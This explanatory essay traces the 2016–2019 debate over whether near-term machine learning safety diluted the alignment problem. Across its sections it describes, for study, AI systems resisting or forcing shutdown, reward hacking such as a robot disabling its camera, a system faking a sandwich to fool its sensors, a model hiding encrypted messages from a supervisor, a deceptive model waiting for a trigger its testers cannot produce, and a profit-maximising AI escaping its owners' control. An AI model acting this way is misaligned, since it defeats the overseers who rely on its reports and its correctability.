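# Whether near-term machine learning safety diluted the alignment problem: the dispute of 2016–2019 and what followed

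## How "AI safety" came to cover both self-driving cars and superintelligence

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The term now covers both stopping self-driving cars from crashing and stopping a future machine, far more capable than any person, from wiping out humanity. Until about 2015, the people who used it mostly meant the second kind of work. Over the next four years it spread to research on the everyday failures of existing machine learning systems, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Some people who feared a catastrophe objected that the broader term no longer identified the hard problem, and that success on easier problems now looked like progress on the hard one. Others replied that experiments on real systems were the only way to learn whether a safety idea worked.

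The alignment problem is how to make very capable AI systems pursue what their designers, or humanity as a whole, intend. The best-known example comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Suppose somebody gives an extremely capable machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It may make the most by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and blocking anyone who interferes. The machine works correctly but has the wrong goal, and the goal is hard to fix. Burden et al. (2023) explain in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that a machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

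### Friendly AI and the control problem

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of organised research to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, called the same difficulty "the control problem" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

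MIRI's research was mathematical, and much of it was called agent foundations, which tried to work out how an ideal reasoning agent should think and decide. One result, by Nate Soares and colleagues, concerns a machine with an off switch and can be reached without running a program. A machine that maximises a score must attach some value to having the switch pressed. If that value is too low, the machine has a reason to prevent this, and if it is too high, the machine has a reason to cause it. Burden et al. add that making the machine value shutdown and continued operation equally also fails, because it then has a reason to gamble and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

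A separate literature dealt with how to build ethics into machines that act with some autonomy. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, list several names for this work, including machine ethics, robot ethics, machine morals and "ethicALife". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thought ethics was the wrong starting point and proposed a field of "AI safety engineering" instead. The Lifeboat Foundation (2025), in *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”*, credits him with inventing the phrase "AI safety" in a 2011 paper, though a prize announcement is weak evidence of who used it first. The phrase's early meaning is clearer, because a common theme in the work Yampolskiy described was confining a superintelligent program in sealed hardware. By August 2014, MIRI (2014) was also writing about "AI safety engineering", in a discussion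 of how hard it would be to verify an AI that acts on its own in any domain.

Few mainstream AI researchers took part in any of this. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, explained why in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. For years, he said, the idea of advanced machines harming society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. Some researchers heard any talk of risk as an attack on their field. Even sympathetic researchers had nothing obvious to work on, because there was no agreed technical framework. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Russell's two interviewers and then a Stanford graduate student, helped supply a framework two years later.

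### Russell's "value alignment"

In November 2014 Russell wrote a short essay for Edge, an online forum where scientists debate. Its main proposal was that AI research should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge publicised the argument on 8 December in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). Russell called the task the value alignment problem. A 2002 conference paper on AI had already used "value alignment", and Russell later said he had not coined it, but the essay put the phrase into circulation. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

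Russell used the phrase broadly from the beginning, writing in the essay that even fairly unintelligent systems would need a solution if they were to operate among people. In an answer to Edge's 2015 annual question, Russell gave two reasons for the research. Misaligned values in machines more capable than humans could cause "species-ending problems". The "much more immediate" reason was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. Russell imagined a robot that learns what its owner likes by watching the owner make coffee in the morning. The idea that self-driving cars and superintelligence pose versions of one problem therefore came from someone who took extinction seriously, before "AI safety" had become the usual name.

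### 2015: "AI safety" becomes the usual name

"AI safety" came to cover both self-driving cars and superintelligence in 2015, largely through one organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January. The meeting was officially called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but by October the organisers were calling it an "AI safety conference", as in the title of the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Conn (2015) reports in *2015*, the institute's review of its year, that Elon Musk gave $10 million for a programme of "AI safety research grants", which drew nearly 300 applications, and that 37 teams shared a first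 round of $7 million.

The programme was to carry out a deliberately broad agenda that came out of the meeting. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities cover unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and computer science for "robust" AI. The long-term priorities cover systems that surpass human performance at most cognitive tasks. Nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting these priorities.

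The four technical headings in the short-term half are verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a proof: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a valid proof can still go wrong if the assumptions φ are false in the real world, or if the requirements ψ are a poor statement of what people want. Validity concerns the second problem. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The paperclip machine has the same flaw on a larger scale, which makes it easy to see why one name for both kinds of problem seemed reasonable. Russell and colleagues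 also begin the long-term half with verification, arguing that provable guarantees become more valuable as systems become more powerful.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) did more than any other paper to establish the wider sense of "AI safety" among machine learning researchers. It came from inside the mainstream of the field. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

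Their subject is accidents, which they define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. An accident happens when a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. Amodei and colleagues sort the causes by where the process went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective. The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. Or the objective may be right and the trouble may come from the learning process itself, through poor training data or reckless experimenting. Five problems follow from this, and a fictional robot that cleans an office illustrates each of them:

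- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because the quickest route to the mess runs through it, and nobody mentioned vases.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether an object is theirs.
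- **Safe exploration:** a robot that tries out mopping strategies must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** habits that worked in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

An obvious way to protect the vase and prevent other side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, for example by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room and its starting state. But a robot under that penalty will also resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which the robot does nothing. This avoids the problem, but doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a known safe plan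 as the baseline instead, and they warn that the result still depends on how one measures distance. Depending on the measure, a spinning fan counts as no change at all or as constant change.

Several of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already been discussed among people concerned with superintelligence. The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward signal, and credits MIRI with having studied wireheading "at a more philosophical level". But it frames the problems differently, treating "AI safety" as the public's name for reducing accident risk. On that definition, a misdirected superintelligence is one possible accident among many, and the paper adds that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking such extreme scenarios. The definition excludes fairness, which Amodei and colleagues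 say they strongly support work on. They call accidents "another class of problem" and give fairness one line in a list of related topics.

### Robustness, fairness and reliability

Three kinds of research on present systems recur in the later quarrel, and in 2016 mostly different people did them.

Reliability means that a system consistently does what its specification requires under the conditions its designers planned for. Engineers of cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery) had the strongest record on reliability. Amodei and colleagues highlight the effort to formally verify the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. They also note that these engineers had done little with modern machine learning, where formal verification is often impossible.

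Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working on unusual, shifted or deliberately misleading inputs. (Russell and colleagues use "robust" more broadly, for any system whose benefits are guaranteed.) Machine learning researchers worked on it, along with security specialists who studied what an attacker could do to a learned system. Formally, a system learns from data with one distribution, $p_0$, and then meets data with another, $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues want the system to perform well often on $p^*$ and to detect when it is performing badly. Speech recognition systems of the time did neither when faced with noise or unfamiliar accents, making more errors and usually being overconfident in their wrong transcriptions.

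One standard method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same, so that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$. Researchers can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples that will be common in deployment count for more, and estimate from the training data how the system will do. If the two distributions differ greatly, a few examples receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. The worse problem for safety, as Amodei and colleagues point out, is that nobody can test the assumption, so a system that depends on it may fail silently.

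Fairness researchers measure and try to reduce unequal treatment of groups by automated systems. For instance, they check whether a program that screens loan applicants wrongly rejects one group more often than another. The field included computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, and from 2018 it had its own annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness researchers had little contact with robustness researchers, and less with MIRI, but people in the existential-risk community often grouped all of this work as "short-term safety" and called their own concern "long-term safety".

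### "AI alignment", 2016–2018

As "AI safety" widened, people who wanted a name for the original problem increasingly used "alignment", a term Yudkowsky had taken up in 2015. In 2016 Christiano still preferred "AI control" for the problem of ensuring that AI systems do not competently pursue the wrong thing, but by 2018 he had changed his blog's title from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, a researcher at Berkeley, began the *Alignment Newsletter*, and in July the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened. Russell's longer phrase, "value alignment", had meanwhile reached a wider audience. In 2016 Russell received more than $5.5 million for a new Berkeley centre with value alignment among its main objectives, according to the Future of Life Institute, and in January 2017 Duck of Minerva (2017), a blog about world politics, explained the "Value Alignment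 Problem" to its readers and credited Russell.

David Krueger (2026), in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, writes that "alignment" meant the hard technical core of preventing an AI catastrophe, which was how to build a system that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. That describes MIRI's usage well but Russell's less well, since Russell had household robots in mind from the first essay onwards.

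### Krueger's account of why the name widened

Krueger is a machine learning researcher who has long worked on existential risk and was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute. In a companion post, Krueger writes that people worried about extinction took up the name "AI safety" around 2015 and stretched it to include things like preventing self-driving cars from crashing, in order to make their concern respectable. Krueger gives *Concrete Problems* as an example and thinks the effort partly succeeded.

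This is one participant's recollection, more than ten years after the events. Krueger presents it as a personal view and cites no document in which anyone states such a plan. Some evidence from the time points the same way. Russell's remarks to GiveWell show that the subject had a poor reputation. When Russell's essay on value alignment came out, one reader in MIRI's online circle openly recommended the new phrase as branding, because it would let MIRI present a well-defined technical subfield to companies and universities without the "fate of humanity" attached. But this reader was a bystander, and the suggestion was about "value alignment" rather than "AI safety".

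The written record also supports a less strategic explanation. Russell argued that cars and superintelligent machines share a problem, and Amodei and colleagues say they avoided extreme scenarios because discussion of them tends to lack precision. Someone could believe this and still welcome the respectability, so the two explanations are compatible. Krueger gives better evidence of the effect than of the motive. Yarin Gal, the other research director at the British institute, called himself an "AI safety researcher" but not an "AI existential safety researcher". Krueger's colleagues had by then popularised the narrower title because the older one had become too broad for them.

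## The charge that machine learning research took the name and signalled progress it did not make

Near-term machine learning safety is research on the failures of present or soon-to-be-deployed learning systems. Its critics make three complaints that are easy to conflate: it took over the name "AI safety", it gave an impression of progress towards preventing a catastrophe, and it did not make that progress.

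The charge of dilution depends on three claims: that work called "safety" does not make a catastrophe less likely, that outsiders believe it does, and that they therefore send less money or fewer researchers towards the hard problem. If fixing the errors of image classifiers does make a catastrophe less likely, then people who feel reassured by a growing pile of such papers are right to, and the shared name does no harm. If the work does nothing about catastrophe but everybody knows this, the name misleads nobody, just as nobody expects food safety inspectors to prevent plane crashes.

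Between 2016 and 2019 most critics made only one or two of these complaints, and some of their sharpest remarks had other targets.

### The name

Each December, an anonymous donor published a long comparison of organisations working on AI risk to help others decide where to give. The December 2018 review shows how widely people were using the name. It lists self-driving cars, unemployment and bias as topics that "often get mentioned as AI Safety issues". The donor did not want to fund work on these topics unless it had some direct bearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

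The donor argued that private companies would solve the problem of car crashes by themselves, because a crash hurts a few people in one place and is expensive for the manufacturer. The donor attributed unemployment more to economic policy and inflexible labour markets than to robots, and argued that a machine able to replace people in nearly every job would more or less be AGI, which would make survival the first worry. The donor thought most discussion of bias came from people annoyed that systems learn from data and not from the moral views of their critics. The public might in theory learn from biased systems how hard it is to give a machine human values, but the donor doubted that this happened in practice.

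The donor's argument about cars is reasonable advice for a charity, but it concerns who will pay for the work and doesn't settle whether the work deserves the name. The argument about bias is poor. The donor discussed no particular study, and a lender whose program wrongly rejects one group more often than another has a problem whatever its critics' motives. The list does show that by 2018 somebody who cared about extinction had to tell readers which "AI safety" topics to ignore.

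Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected mildly to the name. In a February 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he called the field "AI alignment", following Stuart Russell, and said that other people used "AI control", "AI safety" or "AI risk", none of which he really liked. He gave no reason and did not accuse anyone of taking the name. Since he also disliked "AI control", which had not spread to self-driving cars, the broader use of "AI safety" cannot fully explain his dislike of these names.

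### The impression of progress

Andrew Critch, who helped write MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning research, gave the fullest account from those years of how a false impression could arise. Advisers were telling people worried about AI to take jobs in capabilities research, which aims to increase what AI systems can do, so that they would be in a position to help make the technology safe. Critch thought this was bad advice and explained why in an email, which a correspondent posted online as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018). "X-risk" means existential risk.

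Critch worried that the recruits would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their ordinary work was "relevant to safety". He was not worried that they would speed AI up, or that they would fail to change their employers' culture and lose heart. Companies would fill with people who sincerely cared about safety and did nothing about it, and their presence would create "a false sense of security that something relevant is being done". The later word "safety-washing" can therefore apply to an organisation where nobody intends to deceive, because each recruit only has to believe something flattering about their own job.

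Critch had seen the same pattern in other fields. Some environmentalists say they are working on climate change when they study the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree, and some political scientists say they are working on nuclear war when they extend an edge case of a theorem about voting. To detect such cases, Critch asked how the research would have an impact. Often the researcher was not sure but felt that it must be relevant somehow. Others said that the work could help with one thing, which could help with another, which could perhaps help with the climate. The chance of success falls quickly with each added step. If each of three steps has a one-in-five chance of working, the chance that all three work is less than one in a hundred. Critch contrasted these people with climate scientists who had at least roughly estimated their own chance of finding a bacterium that could safely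 remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Critch did not object to studying tree roots. He thought society could fund such work as intellectual freedom, as long as everyone agreed that this was the purpose. Otherwise the result is "false pretenses" about which gaps in the world's research somebody is seriously trying to fill. This is very close to the charge of dilution, since the fault lies in the label and in what other people infer from it.

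In 2018 Critch was criticising advice to join capabilities research, and did not extend the argument to near-term safety work. Critch said that standing near a dangerous technology does not help "unless you're doing technical safety research", which implies that technical safety research does help. The argument could easily be extended, because a researcher who fears extinction and spends the week lowering the error rate of an image classifier has the same motive to describe the work generously, and a better excuse, since the work is already called "safety". Critch's email was also a warning about the future. Critch called the pattern extremely common among people who care about climate change or nuclear war and did not want to see it replicated in AI safety, but named no AI company or paper where it had already happened. Critch did not grade particular research areas by their value against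 extinction until 2020.

The anonymous donor came closer to accusing safety researchers themselves. In a review in December 2017, the donor welcomed about 95 papers that had taken up the call by Amodei and colleagues in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but was unsure how much credit they could take for inspiring one of the papers. That paper described a way for a system to learn by imitating an expert, exploring a little but never straying far from what the expert would do. The donor thought it was largely an extension of an earlier paper on self-driving cars, which suggests that it might have been written anyway. If many of the 95 were like this, the count measured how widely *Concrete Problems* was cited more than how much safety research had grown.

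The donor then refused to give much credit to work that improves "local" safety without addressing the big problems, arguing that it "probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". This was a severe and direct accusation, because it made such work harmful and not merely irrelevant. The donor did not explain the reasoning, but presumably a more reliable system is easier to sell, and sales pay for more capable systems. The donor wrote that there were many papers of this kind but named none in the review, so readers could not check the judgment.

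A year later the donor's complaint was about quality. AI safety had become more respectable and better funded, which drew in new researchers, and the donor thought they had produced a considerable amount of poor work that peer review was failing to stop. Such papers might raise the citation count of *Concrete Problems*, but they could also use up scarce funding and put off good researchers by giving the field a bad name. However, the donor's example was papers whose whole message was "just use ML to learn ethics". Those are bad papers about the hard problem, so they do not show that research on robustness was bad or was passed off as something else.

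### MIRI's test for a solution

A critic who says that the work made no progress on preventing catastrophe needs a standard for progress. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), published by MIRI and written by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, provided one. It set out eight research problems and required that any solution also work on systems much more capable than those of the time. It called a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if the solution depends on the system not knowing a fact that it could discover, or not thinking of a particular strategy.

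One of their own examples shows how the test works. Suppose that somebody wants a system to make sure that a person gets lunch. The trainers place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and people label the readings from food as good and the other readings as bad. Or a person in the room presses a button, which delivers a reward, whenever there is food. The system has to work out from this what the trainers want, and two goals fit the evidence:

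- $G_1$: there is food in the room.
- $G_2$: the camera, the scale and the person all register food.

$G_1$ and $G_2$ agree on every training example because none of the examples contains a fake sandwich. Collecting more such data, or improving the system's score on it, therefore cannot show which goal the system has learned.

At first this makes no difference. If the system cannot make a convincing fake, it can only get the instruments to register food by bringing food, so a system with goal $G_2$ delivers lunch every day and does perfectly in any test of reliability. Later, a more capable version finds that it can produce an object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the person are. If the fake is easier or more certain than the real thing, the system will make the fake, even though its goal has not changed. The original solution fails the test because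 the lunches had always depended on the system's inability to make a convincing fake.

Adding sensors, such as a second camera, makes cheating harder, but the system still has a reason to cheat. Taylor and colleagues thought this strategy was unlikely to work on highly capable systems. They wanted a system whose goal concerned the room itself, so that it would give a low rating to any plan to fool every sensor, even one that would succeed. They presented this as a problem for future research.

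The example also shows why a critic might distrust a rising score. Taylor and colleagues point out that greater capability can make a system worse at what its designers want. A program that learns a video game by maximising its score will play properly until it is good enough to find a glitch that gives it unearned points, which it will then exploit. A safety technique tested only on the weaker program would have looked like a success.

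Taylor and colleagues also wanted much stronger guarantees than machine learning researchers usually seek, namely that after a certain period the system makes "zero significant mistakes". One existing method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. That is useful in ordinary applications, but they judged it insufficient where a single error might be disastrous. They were more interested in a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. They applied it to an old parable about an army program that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. If a KWIK learner were considering both tank type and brightness, the two hypotheses would give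 different answers for an American tank in sunshine, so it would ask.

Under certain conditions, KWIK learners make no critical errors. But efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct. The approach that came closest to MIRI's standard was therefore far from usable in a powerful system. Since every known method failed that standard, failing it does not by itself distinguish near-term safety research from MIRI's own work. To support the charge, a critic would need to show that MIRI's research was progressing towards meeting the standard and that the other research was not.

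### Whether easy problems lead to hard ones

In his interview with Yudkowsky, Harris suggested that society might deal with dangerous AI piece by piece, as it deals with malicious code. Yudkowsky replied that this approach does not scale. He said there was "no continuity" between fending off small programs that try to break into a computer and fending off something smarter than you, and that better anti-virus software would never turn into a defence against superintelligence.

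He had explained earlier that people cannot list everything a smarter opponent might try, because it may use facts about the world that they do not know. Somebody in the Middle Ages might understand how damp towels cool a room, but would not recognise the design of a compressor-driven air conditioner as a solution even while looking at it. Blocking known attacks therefore does not protect against an opponent that can find unknown ones, which is the reason for the rule that a solution must not depend on the system's failure to think of something.

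Yudkowsky also argued, citing human evolution, that the methods then in use for getting AI systems to do what people want would not work on a general intelligence. Natural selection optimised people only for spreading copies of their genes, yet they ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to maximise their genetic fitness. Machine learning also adjusts a system, step by step, to do better on a single measure. If engineers pushed this far enough to produce a general intelligence, Yudkowsky expected it to score well on the measure during training but have different goals. He did not consider AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, a counterexample, because it had no general model of the world and did not reflect on itself.

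This is a serious argument, but it rests on an analogy with one case, natural selection, which could not inspect and correct what it produced as engineers can. Yudkowsky's "no continuity" remark is also less damaging to near-term safety research than it sounds, because he was talking about anti-virus software, which has little in common with a superintelligent machine. Robustness researchers study learned systems, and a dangerous future machine may well be one too. Continuity is more plausible there, though the sandwich example shows how it could still fail.

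A commenter on *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* gave a different reason to expect little from the existing safety work of MIRI's competitors, and perhaps of MIRI as well. Some researchers, the commenter wrote, use present techniques to build prototypes of safe systems, which the field will discard as it advances. Others look for flaws and guard against them, but flaws are specific to particular systems. For example, the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character, and this design choice produced many security holes and an industry devoted to them. That industry would not exist if C had not become popular. The commenter wanted safety researchers to find out which kinds of AI could most easily become secure and promote those, just as someone worried about computer security in the 1980s might have done best by promoting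 a different language.

The discussion soon turned to vulnerability to adversarial examples, which may not be an accident of this sort. Adversarial examples are inputs altered very slightly to make a system misclassify them, and they were a main subject of robustness research. A second commenter argued that any classifier built mostly from linear parts will be vulnerable if it makes any errors at all and its inputs have many dimensions. The evidence was a result by Justin Gilmer and colleagues about points spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If a model misclassifies even a small fixed fraction of the sphere, a typical point lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of an error.

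In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction is called north. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1, and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole. The edge of that cap is only about $2.3/\sqrt{d}$ above the equator, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, which is few for a photograph, a typical point is therefore about 0.023 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. A single cap is the best case, because scattering the errors brings them closer to the other points.

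So at least one problem that robustness researchers studied does not seem to depend on which technology happened to win, although real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. This answers the comparison with C, but it does not show that solving the problem would make a catastrophe less likely. Jon Gauthier, a computational linguist, argued in a 2018 essay that safety work on present systems might not carry over to later ones.

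### What MIRI's researchers said about work on present systems

In their writing from those years, the people most worried about extinction mostly welcomed *Concrete Problems* rather than treating it as an intrusion.

Taylor and colleagues call both the paper by Amodei and colleagues and MIRI's own theoretical agenda valuable, and expect the alignment problem to need both theoretical and applied research. They say that some of their topics came out of conversations with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the Amodei paper. They also compare individual problems across the two papers. Their first problem is to build a system that notices when its training data do not settle a question. They say its underlying technical challenge is the same as that of robustness to distributional change in the Amodei paper, so MIRI's own list included a central problem of near-term safety research.

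Amodei and colleagues ask how people can supervise a system when frequent checks take a lot of time or money, while Taylor and colleagues ask how people can supervise a system that may be deceiving them, even when checks take neither. Some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect, even for a more intelligent supervisor. For example, a program that draws pictures of cats could hide encrypted messages in the least important digits of the image, which should look random anyway. A supervisor without the key could not tell these pictures from ordinary ones, however intelligent the supervisor was.

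Yudkowsky took a similar line in 2017, when he was arguing against researchers who thought it was too early to do anything useful about AGI. He cited three papers, including *Concrete Problems*, as evidence that there was work to do at once. In the 2018 interview he told Harris that people at MIRI, DeepMind and elsewhere were beginning to ask what experiments with current technology could teach them about alignment, and that the technical side was becoming more practical as a result. He worried that this was not happening fast enough. He also said there that current methods do not scale, so he evidently saw no contradiction between expecting present techniques to fail and wanting people to experiment with them.

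By the end of the decade the disagreements were plainer, but they were of many kinds. The MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris said in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), an online question session held that November, that the field was "growing in an awkward way". He said that many people were entering it with quite different pictures of the problem, and that newcomers had to choose a direction knowing that at least half the "experts" would think it misguided. Shlegeris did not blame near-term research for this or say that anybody had misused the name, though his remarks could be read as a complaint about dilution. He was speaking for himself, and the main disagreements he described were between groups that all worked on aligning very powerful systems.

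Shlegeris also found a use for methods like those of robustness researchers. He sketched a plan for aligning a learned system. The plan had several parts, each of which could be weaker if the others were stronger. One part was an adversarial search for questions that would make the system behave unacceptably. Another was interpretability, meaning tools that show what a network is computing. He thought the search could catch many failures, but not a system that was deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a system might behave well until it saw a signal its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. He believed people would need interpretability to catch a system like this.

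Shlegeris said he would stop working on alignment if people such as Yudkowsky, Christiano, MIRI's Nate Soares and Dario Amodei all thought the problem was solved. Christiano and Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems*.

### Why the written record is thin

There are few direct accusations from 2016 to 2019. The donor refused in the reviews to credit "local" safety work but named no papers. Critch warned about a pattern that had not yet clearly reached AI safety. Yudkowsky disliked the name and doubted the methods, but he recommended some of the research. None of them wrote that machine learning researchers had taken the name "AI safety" from the people who used it first.

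The complaint may have been common in conversation but almost absent from print, partly because people kept their criticism private. In 2018 the donor described a "conspiracy of silence" about poor work, which spared people's feelings and took no effort. Several times, and only by chance, the donor had heard respected colleagues argue persuasively that an admired piece of research was very bad. The donor disliked the custom but largely followed it. Shlegeris described something similar between the alignment groups, each of which had decided that it was unlikely to convince the others and had gone its own way. Several held beliefs based on arguments they were reluctant to share. In November 2018 MIRI also announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default.

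That makes later testimony useful, although it is less reliable evidence of what people thought at the time than their own words from those years. Looking back in 2026, Krueger described the dilution far more bluntly than Critch or Yudkowsky did in anything they published in 2018, but said that people worried about extinction had stretched the name. By that account, the name was diluted, but machine learning researchers did not take it from anybody.

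## The case for counting work on present systems as AI safety

Defenders of research on existing systems gave four main reasons why it also matters for far more capable ones. First, experiments give feedback that speculation cannot. Second, advanced AI may grow out of present methods. Third, concrete problems attract machine learning researchers, who had been put off by talk of extinction. Fourth, present harms and possible future ones come from the same habits and institutions. A person can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had co-authors who relied on different ones.

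### What *Concrete Problems* promised

Amodei and colleagues promise too little to fit the charge of dilution, which supposes that somebody presented easier work as progress towards preventing a catastrophe. They offer "five possible research problems" and some ways to approach them, without claiming that solving all five would make a superintelligence safe. They call their ideas preliminary on side effects and reward hacking, the problems closest to the paperclip story. But they expect empirical work on modern systems to be "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. In their conclusion they call small accidents a concrete threat once learning systems control factories and health care. They find the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, but think it prudent to develop an approach that will stay relevant as systems become more powerful.

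The paper's two lead authors described its time horizon differently. When it came out in June, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "long-term research questions" that were minor at the time but would matter for future systems. Two months later, Amodei described the paper's focus as shorter-term issues when questioned by Seth Baum, who ran the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*).

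Amodei also recalled headlines along the lines of "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", and was pleased that reporters had seen serious engineers at work and not an alarm about killer robots. A critic could worry that people who read only such headlines might easily conclude that Google had the risk under control, and would never see the paper's cautious wording. That is a guess about readers, though, and Amodei was quoting the headlines from memory.

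### Feedback from experiments

Amodei became interested in safety after seeing systems that worked well until they were given unfamiliar inputs, such as speech recognisers that failed on new accents. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, which Amodei put down partly to training data that included monkeys but mostly white people. The software made a confident guess when it should have detected that a picture was unlike anything in its data.

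Researchers can check both parts of this explanation. They can add the missing photographs and see whether the error disappears, or leave them out and see whether the software can learn to hold back when a picture is unfamiliar. This is what Amodei meant by the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. Olah similarly argued that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical, so it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

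Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, was glad that somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, and called his disagreement with them "tactical". In his view, Bostrom's scenarios are what happens when the five problems occur in a system more powerful than people. He therefore hoped that work on the weak versions of these problems, if done in the right way, would be relevant to the strong ones, but he had no result to support this yet.

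Critics reply that experiments reveal only the failures that today's systems are capable of. MIRI's lunch machine passes every test until it can make a fake sandwich. Research on scalable oversight, one of the five problems, has the same limit. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, at the end of 2025, that people cannot reliably check the work of a system smarter than they are. He thought researchers had not really faced this problem yet, because they could still read through what current models did and understand it. On that view, nine years of experiments had taught researchers a good deal about supervising AI but had not tested the case that worried Bostrom.

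Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different worry in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. When people learn how to align a system better, others can use that knowledge to make systems more capable, so alignment remains in "catch-up mode". Interpretability research, for example, will probably reveal flaws in a system's architecture early on, and fixing those flaws makes the system stronger. Soares therefore accepts that experiments teach people something, but objects to who benefits. His objection is too broad, because it counts against nearly any research that improves people's understanding of AI, including research whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

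### Present methods as a guide to future ones

Amodei's hope depends on later systems resembling present ones. Paul Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argued for taking that possibility seriously in an essay of November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a machine that can replicate human behaviour and is built with existing learning methods and much more computing power and data, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%.

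To show why this would be dangerous, he imagined a company run for maximum profit using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The company might sell cheaper goods, but it might also influence governments and extort its rivals. While the company is weak, the law can restrain it, and its shareholders can collect the profits as long as they control its hardware and its reward. Once it is much more powerful than its owners and the police, there is no ready way to make it serve anyone's interests. Developers could agree to deploy only deliberately weakened systems, but whoever broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

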